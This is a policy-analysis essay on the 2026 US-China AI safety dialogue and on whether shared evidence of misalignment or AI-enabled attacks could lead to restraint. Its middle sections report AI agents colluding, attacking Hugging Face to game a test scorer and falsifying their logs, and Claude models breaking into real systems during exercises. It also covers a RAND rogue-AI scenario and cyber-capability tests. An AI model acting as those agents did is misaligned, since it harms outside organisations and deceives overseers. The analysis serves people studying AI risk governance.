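On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the dialogue should cover. The dialogue's aims were to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected new areas of risk management to emerge as the technology advanced, but warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

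This agenda covers only exchanging safety practices and warning of incidents, the second and third of the five forms of restraint. Bessent proposed no limits on particular uses or on development. In May he had described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. His emphasis had since moved to a danger that the governments pose to each other, a misunderstanding between two systems.

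Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

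Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His support for guardrails was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave the technology alone, but he also said on the day he spoke to NBC that he would not allow strong regulation of it.

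It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither government appears to have publicised a meeting of officials to compare testing methods, and neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks after the trip mentions a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation, or talks between officials around it, as the exchange.

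Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business is mainly about trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had hollowed out the G20's own agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. That leaves room for an announcement on AI, but neither government has said it plans one.

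### Competition in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, because renting there had been a way around the earlier controls. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy, and only under licence.

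He saw no conflict between these restrictions and the agreement on military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He thought American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

China was also competing. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes its appeal to developing countries as a promise to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. Looser chip controls were also among Xi's main requests in Washington in September. The United States tightened them in November, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. The controls had been one of China's main grievances at Geneva in 2024, but by November 2026 Beijing seemed willing to talk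 about safety without concessions on chips.

### What sceptics and supporters make of the agreements

Sceptics point to how little the two governments have promised. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, accepts that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe. But she says both have also stressed how much AI matters for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published at Stanford University, the sociologist Junmin Wang calls the May summit's results on science and technology almost unfruitful.

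Some of the criticism comes from China. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that their government had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. The analysts warned that strategic competition would overshadow the dialogue unless both governments brought their policies into line with their stated aims.

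Supporters value the agreements more for the habits they might create than for their content. Quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal rapport. Some analysts think the AI dialogue will matter more in the long run than the extension of the trade truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

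Both readings fit what has happened so far. The sceptics are right that neither government has given up anything it wanted, and the earlier talks in Geneva began politely and then lapsed. The supporters' case depends on officials meeting when no summit is near and on both governments using the channel when an incident embarrasses them. There is no public evidence yet that they do either.

### Why the turn came in 2026

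China's stated reasons for talking have changed little since Geneva. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September Guo described the dialogue as integral to the "constructive" and stable relationship that Xi wants with the United States, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. This closely resembles the purpose that Geopolitechs attributed to the Chinese delegation in 2024. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that a fair relationship includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He was speaking of the relationship as a whole, but the phrase would also rule out pursuing a decisive lead in AI.

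The US government changed its position more than the Chinese government did in 2026. The administration had been lukewarm about safety talks, but it agreed to a dialogue in May and proposed an incident channel in September. Any explanation of the move toward talks has to account for this change.

The summit calendar explains much of the timing of the talks. In November 2025 Trump accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing and invited him to Washington in return, months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Both visits would probably have gone ahead without any AI scare, and officials would have looked for something to announce. After the May summit, Wang Yi urged both sides to prepare for the autumn visit and "secure more outcomes of cooperation", in remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A dialogue on AI is an easy outcome because it requires little of either government.

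But summits do not always produce AI talks. Trump and Xi also met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, where they agreed on a trade truce but did not set up an AI dialogue. Something seems to have made Washington more interested in AI talks between October and May.

Mythos is the best-supported explanation for the talks. Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities about five weeks before the Beijing summit, and MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point. Bessent's CNBC interview also supports this explanation. He called Mythos a "step function jump" in power shortly before announcing that the two governments would discuss guardrails. He said the purpose was to keep such models from non-state actors, which fits a fear that they would use them for hacking. But he did not say that Mythos had led to the talks, and he mentioned it alongside coming releases from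 OpenAI and Google. He also said the American lead had made talks possible. Trump, asked about guardrails in the same week, talked mostly about winning the race and about new medicines.

Bessent and He Lifeng already met regularly for trade consultations, so they could add AI to an existing agenda. The consultations cannot fully explain why the governments began talking about AI, because seven rounds had passed without an AI dialogue. Trade may still have given both governments a reason to keep the talks friendly. The United States wanted China to buy farm goods and ship more rare earths, and China wanted lower tariffs and better chips.

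The break-ins of summer 2026, in which AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests, came too late to explain the dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed to it in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The break-ins could explain the incident channel, which was new in September. The circumstantial case is fairly good. Washington proposed a way to report AI incidents soon after a series of them, and analysts at Tsinghua CISS cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason sustained communication had become more vital. But Bessent was already talking about a joint protocol in May, and the incident channel could have come from that idea without any break-ins.

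American AI companies were asking for something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council on 23 September to build towards a global alert system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Bessent had made his proposal to the Chinese three days earlier, so the two executives' speeches could not have prompted it, although the companies may already have made the same case in private.

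Alarm about AI also grew in the United States in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, and Amodei and Altman both announced that their companies would slow development. This pressure came before the Washington summit but well after the decision to start a dialogue. Trump publicly resisted it, saying that "Whoever wins with AI wins". If public opinion influenced him, it moved him towards a measure that did not slow American companies. In Shenzhen, two weeks after his party's losses in the midterm elections, the main political gain available to Trump at home was probably an agricultural deal. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expected such a deal to help him politically and to be easier to reach than one on AI.

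The most plausible account is that Mythos gave American officials a reason to discuss AI safety with China, and that summits and trade talks they had already planned gave them the opportunity. The evidence for Mythos's role is mostly the order of events and one official's television interview, so that part could easily be wrong. Even if it is right, the two governments concluded from Mythos only that talking was worthwhile, and neither has acted as if the danger made holding back the better choice.

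Whether the AI talks outlast the trade truce may show why the two governments are holding them. If the truce lapses in January and officials keep meeting about AI, they are probably motivated more by fear of a shared danger than by trade. If the talks stop when the truce does, they were probably a by-product of it.

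## Shared evidence of dangerous misalignment

Fear of hackers with powerful models seems to have contributed more to the 2026 talks than fear of the models themselves. Both governments can oppose hackers and still race each other. Evidence of misalignment would be harder to ignore, because a government that doubts its own laboratories can control their systems has less reason to rush development.

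### What the evidence would have to show

Models misbehave every day, mostly in small ways that give no government a reason to change its policy toward a rival. To count as a trigger event, evidence of misalignment would have to meet four conditions:

1. The behaviour was harmful and nobody asked for it.
2. The scale matters. Either the harm was large, or the same behaviour would do large harm in a model with more ability or more access.
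3. The other side's models are likely to do the same. The cause would have to be something that laboratories in both countries do, such as rewarding models in training for finishing tasks.
4. No simple fault explains it. If a badly configured server is the whole story, the remedy is to fix the server.

Harm is the easiest of these to prove, and the likelihood of recurrence is probably the hardest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says investigators of an incident should establish whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances, whether its developer can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Political attention to the incident may fade before the investigation ends.

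### How far a rival could believe it

Each government also has to believe the evidence, and much of it would come from companies in the rival country. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from least to most believable.

| Kind of evidence | Why a rival might believe it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own report | Companies rarely gain by admitting that their models broke into someone's computers | The company may be advertising its model's power or playing down a failure |
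| An outside evaluator's report | The evaluator has no model to sell | The evaluator usually comes from the same country as the company and depends on it for access |
| Replication on the rival's own models | The rival's scientists run the test themselves | They may find nothing and conclude that only the other side has a problem |
| A joint test | Both sides see the same result, and each knows that the other has seen it | Either side may submit an old or weak model |
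| A public disaster | Nobody can deny the damage | The proof of what caused it may be in the developer's private records |

Replicating a finding of dangerous misalignment is more convincing to a government than reading an outside report, because it doesn't require trusting foreigners. A joint test also shows each government that the other has seen the same evidence, and restraint depends on that mutual knowledge. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, says that the United States and Britain have already tested models together and found common risks. The United States and China have not conducted such joint tests.

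It is debatable whether a public disaster belongs at the top. Nobody could deny that a power grid had been wrecked, but the damage would not show that an AI system acted without orders. That proof would probably come from a company's logs, which are the least believable kind of evidence. A disaster would get both governments' attention, but they would need some other kind of evidence to be persuaded of the cause.

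### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

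OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. Some of their tasks were impossible because of unnoticed mistakes in the test. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

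The most troubling part of METR's findings is the agents' written reasoning, which shows that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. Every case METR saw was aimed at the scorer, not at human supervisors. As far as METR could tell, the check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist.

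The break-in clearly meets the first condition, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. It partly meets the second. Hundreds of agents worked together for days, but the damage was small compared with what a hostile state could do. The impossible tasks and the weak separation between agents explain the motive and the opportunity, but not why so many agents went ahead after recognising that the attack was wrong. A simple fault therefore does not fully explain the break-in.

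It is unclear whether Chinese models would do the same. The two questions that would matter most to Beijing are how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover either.

A suspicious Chinese reader could find other reasons for doubt. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators examined and could remove confidential information, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was cut except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It could not run the main model, and it relied on AI agents to read most of the records, though it says they are often unreliable. It also admits that it made some judgement calls in drafting because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.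 These disclosures make METR more believable, but they also show how much an outside evaluator depends on the company.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. But a few cynics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to advertise its technology, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

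### The four Claude incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. It announced them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

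In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

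In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked in most cases, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

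These incidents were smaller than the one at Hugging Face. Each model worked alone, stayed on its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done. But Anthropic provided more evidence for sceptics to examine. It published the full Mythos 5 record for others to analyse, and it built a simulated copy of the incident to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic treats these figures cautiously because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

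Anthropic could not find a single root cause, so it could not tell other developers' engineers what to avoid. It found that the behaviour had generally become rarer in newer models, possibly because of changes in training. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

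Similar behaviour in two companies' models suggests that the problem is not limited to one laboratory. Both companies are American, though, so the incidents do not establish whether Chinese models have the same problem.

### How China responded, and what changed

The break-in at Hugging Face got a lot of attention in China, partly because a Chinese model was used to investigate it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Justin Sherman describes this in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) and takes it as evidence against treating AI security as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss.

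Chinese state media mostly drew a more patriotic lesson. The state newspaper Global Times quoted a technology strategist who blamed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had saved the day, although the model seems to have helped mainly with the investigation afterwards. But the same Global Times article ended with a Fudan University researcher who urged the two countries to monitor and respond to risks together.

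ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that some of the Chinese reaction was more technical. Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to the science ministry, reported METR's findings neutrally, stressed that no human had ordered the attack, and proposed no change in policy. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, worried about agents' persistence, because an agent can keep trying after failing ten thousand times. He said the main lesson for China's industry was not that domestic models beat American ones, and he wanted hard limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access.

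METR and OpenAI published their reports in Chinese and English. This allowed Chinese engineers to judge the reasoning for themselves, although they could not check the records behind it.

Four days after those reports, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel linked to China's state broadcaster, attacked Anthropic and the American idea of AI safety. It accused the United States of labelling cheap, open Chinese models as safety threats in order to hold back a competitor, and argued that both countries needed "a scientific definition that both sides can accept". ChinaTalk reads the article as a warning that Beijing will not borrow its definition of safety from Western thinkers. If ChinaTalk is right, the more a finding depends on Anthropic's word, the less weight Beijing will give it. There is little public sign of a Chinese response to the four Claude incidents specifically.

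Neither government slowed AI development, and the incident channel is the only change between them that the incidents may have helped to cause. Bessent said on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026). When he proposed the channel four days later, he spoke of "common threats" but does not appear to have named an incident as the reason (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). In November he said that each side should be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That description fits the July break-in well and the theft of a model by hackers less well.

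### What Chinese institutions say about loss of control

Beijing has its own evidence that AI might escape human control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them, and signs that several might deceive people strategically. Two months later the Chinese authorities updated their AI safety framework, which now covers the possibility of AI copying itself beyond human control. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* welcomes both steps, but observes that China still discusses such risks much more than its policies address them.

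At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far (Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026)). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" over AI specifically. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have prompted his remarks.

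Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "control" what Western safety researchers mean by it. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the same DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a real change in China's stance and connects it to the country's progress in AI. While Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. By that logic, China will take misalignment more seriously as it catches up.

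According to the Chinese readout, Xi proposed at the White House in September that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). There was still no programme for putting the principle of human control into practice.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects visitors' differing impressions of the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society. Alvin Wang Graylin found that loss of control was largely not a priority for Chinese laboratories, and that most of them treated safety as complying with rules. Regulators still cared most about politically sensitive content. Graylin expects proposals based on loss of control to get little support in Beijing, and proposals against criminals and terrorists to do better. Paul Triolo thinks the visitors should take China's safety community seriously. He describes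 a growing network of Chinese institutes that test advanced models, though none appears to have the legal power to demand a company's model before its release.

Graylin and Triolo are probably describing different people. Triolo visited the institutes whose scientists could replicate an American finding, while Graylin describes the companies that would have to change their behaviour. The institutes would therefore have to take a replication to the leadership, which would then have to order the companies to act. Chinese developers also told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them less computing power for safety testing. That argument serves their interests, but a laboratory short of chips may well cut safety testing first.

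Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University agreed on red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its designers about its ability to do such things. In 2025 more than 200 researchers and former heads of state signed the Call for AI Red Lines, which urged the United Nations to set binding limits.

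Such statements supply much of the common scientific definition that Yuyuan Tantian asked for, and they already have Chinese signatories. They are not evidence that any model has crossed a red line, and the signatories cannot make commitments for a government. The July break-in came close to the red line on cyberattacks, though neither government has said so.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

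The real incidents of 2026 affected American and other outside organisations and killed nobody. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on what American officials might do in a far worse case.

RAND ran the same scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with different players. Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group was all officials. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

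In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

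While the attacker was unknown, the players' views on China depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a strong response to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread.

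The players saw that they could not do all of this at once, because a country mobilising against China near Taiwan can hardly ask it for deep cooperation the same week. They also leaned toward more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks would follow. They looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

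After the revelation, players in all four runs said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of threat to be set up beforehand, because nobody could build one during the crisis. One group added that the rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so a channel that depended on them might fail.

The players still feared China and asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting American weakness. In every run, at least some players also wanted plans for continuing to develop AI during the attack, since they expected to need AI to defend against it. Smith and colleagues therefore found strong support for emergency cooperation but no clear demand for slower development. A common threat from rogue AI could lead two governments to share warnings while still building more AI.

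The exercise is good evidence of what American officials would ask first, because the players in all four runs focused mainly on who was responsible. It provides little evidence of what China would do. No Chinese players took part, so nobody tested whether Beijing would accept an American claim that a machine was to blame. The players were told the truth halfway through, whereas in a real crisis China might have to judge that claim while American forces were on alert. The players also faced no consequences for favouring cooperation, and two hours gave them no time to deal with Congress, allies or an angry public.

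The July break-in shows how easily the two halves of the scenario could separate in practice. OpenAI dates the last serious attack on Hugging Face to 13 July and disclosed its models' role eight days later. If the models had attacked a Chinese company, the incident could have looked to Beijing like an American cyberattack until that disclosure.

### Whether such evidence could work

Evidence of misalignment is usually ambiguous, and people with a reason to race can explain it away. A sceptic may say that the tests were artificial or that the model was only playing a role. Anthropic first classed its incidents as operational failures but changed its mind after closer study, so people need not always settle on the reassuring explanation. The two governments could agree before a test what result would worry them. Officials who had accepted that standard would find it harder, though not impossible,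 to dismiss the result.

Each side can also blame misalignment on the other's poor engineering. Global Times did this within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and Americans could make the same argument. US government researchers found that one DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Such blame could speed up the race, as in Tan's model. Replication is the best reply, because a Chinese institute that found the same behaviour in a Chinese model could not blame American engineering. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on deception suggest that Chinese institutes can make such a finding and are willing to publish it.

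Evidence of dangerous misalignment found in China would probably affect Beijing more than evidence found abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that Beijing will take meaningful action only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority. China's experience with gene editing supports this. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, the government punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of human embryos and set up a national ethics committee. The scandal happened in China, was undeniable and embarrassed the country abroad. But China had much less to lose by restraining gene editing than it would by restraining AI.

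A convincing account of how a model went wrong may reveal how its makers trained it or show attackers what it can do. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes that the two countries share how they run safety tests but withhold the results and the specific methods they use to make models misbehave. This would protect secrets but make the evidence less persuasive. Reproducing an American finding would convince Beijing, but a Chinese laboratory that knows only the general design of the test may be unable to do so. Anthropic's publication of the Mythos 5 record suggests that companies can sometimes release more than the paper proposes.

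The last worry is that people will get used to small incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures came nine days apart, and by mid-September Trump was calling fears of AI a hoax. Each incident ended without a catastrophe, and each company promised repairs. The lower rate of harmful behaviour in newer Claude models is good news, but it also makes it easier to believe that laboratories will solve the problem without any limit on the race. Tan's argument that even a serious warning would not delay deployment adds to this worry, as does the fact that Chernobyl did far more for nuclear safety agreements than the smaller accidents before it.

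But a long series of incidents can also show that a behaviour recurs across companies and countries, which no single incident can do. This requires someone to record the incidents in a common form and decide beforehand how many would be too many, which depends partly on reporting thresholds. Without such a record, officials would judge each new incident against the last one, and a slow rise in danger could look normal at every step.

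## A mass-casualty attack carried out with AI

Governments could hardly explain away an attack that killed thousands of people the way they can explain away small incidents in a laboratory's tests. The United States and China also already know how to oppose human attackers. Many people who favour talks between them would therefore start with the misuse of AI.

### Why misuse looks like the easiest ground

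Both countries are targets. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that people can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Neither government wants terrorists or extortionists to succeed, and neither can contain them alone. Bessent and Xi have both said the two countries should work together to prevent misuse.

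Limits on access also seem to be only a small disadvantage in the AI race. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing medical or security research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. The arrangement may lose Anthropic some customers, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

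In the worked example, a limit of this kind would lower the risk of catastrophe, p, and leave the prize for winning unchanged. That makes the limit easy to accept, but it also lets both governments adopt it and keep racing. An attack could justify strict control over who uses a model without giving either government much reason to slow down.

A rule that developers must vet their users would be easy to follow only for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't check who is using it or take it back. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, whereas the strongest American ones are closed. The rule would therefore burden China much more than the United States.

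### How the kind of attack matters

A contagious disease would give the two countries the strongest shared interest, because it would probably reach both. O'Prey and Teran, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe an exercise for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In its scenario, an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concludes in its report on the exercise (2025) that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, lacks the capabilities and agility to manage the danger. There would also be no immediate sign that an outbreak was deliberate. Investigators might need weeks to show that a virus was engineered, and longer to find out who engineered it.

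A cyberattack on power or water systems would probably hit only one of the two countries, and the other would be an early suspect. American agencies say that a Chinese state group they call Volt Typhoon has hidden inside American infrastructure networks to prepare for a conflict. A Chinese agency replied in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang. The tools used in an attack may not show whether a state or criminals carried it out. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored hackers both use Artex, a program that lets AI agents carry out attacks.

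Cooperation would be hardest after an attack by a group that one government accuses the other of sheltering, such as an extortion gang based in China or an exile group based in the United States. Both governments might agree on who carried out the attack but disagree about who had allowed it. The country attacked would demand arrests, but the two countries have no extradition treaty, and they might hardly discuss limits on AI.

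### What attackers could do by late 2026

Claude Mythos changed expectations about cyberattacks in April 2026. An early version was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 attempts it also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Such systems run power stations and waterworks, so the Cooling Tower result is more relevant to the risk to lives.

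AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

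OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI thinks its results support the rating. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can attack many well-defended real systems through previously unknown flaws without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal. The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

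Real attackers have so far been less inventive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin reports. The NCSC blames attack programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and most of their activity was easy to detect, but they worked faster and more cheaply than people could without AI. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

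Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 had passed the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached the higher one.

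In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2 after an exercise with teams of experts. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

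Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that its method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, whose researchers reviewed the assessment of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, wants new tests, larger trials with human participants, and independent assessments. The laboratories' own evidence suggests that AI makes known biological weapons accessible to more people but does not yet let amateurs invent worse ones.

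### Attacks linked to AI so far

People have already killed with some help from AI, though on a much smaller scale. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, including five pupils, in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the attack but had not alerted the police. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations raised the question of whether the chatbot had coached the attacker, but the magazine did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

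Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, counts more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) reports that police detained a Montreal teenager in August, before any attack took place, and allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan an attack on a school.

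These cases show that attackers used AI, which is easier to establish than whether AI changed the outcome. A killer who asked a chatbot for advice might have killed as many people without it. Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a biological attack, or a deadly attack on infrastructure, to help from AI.

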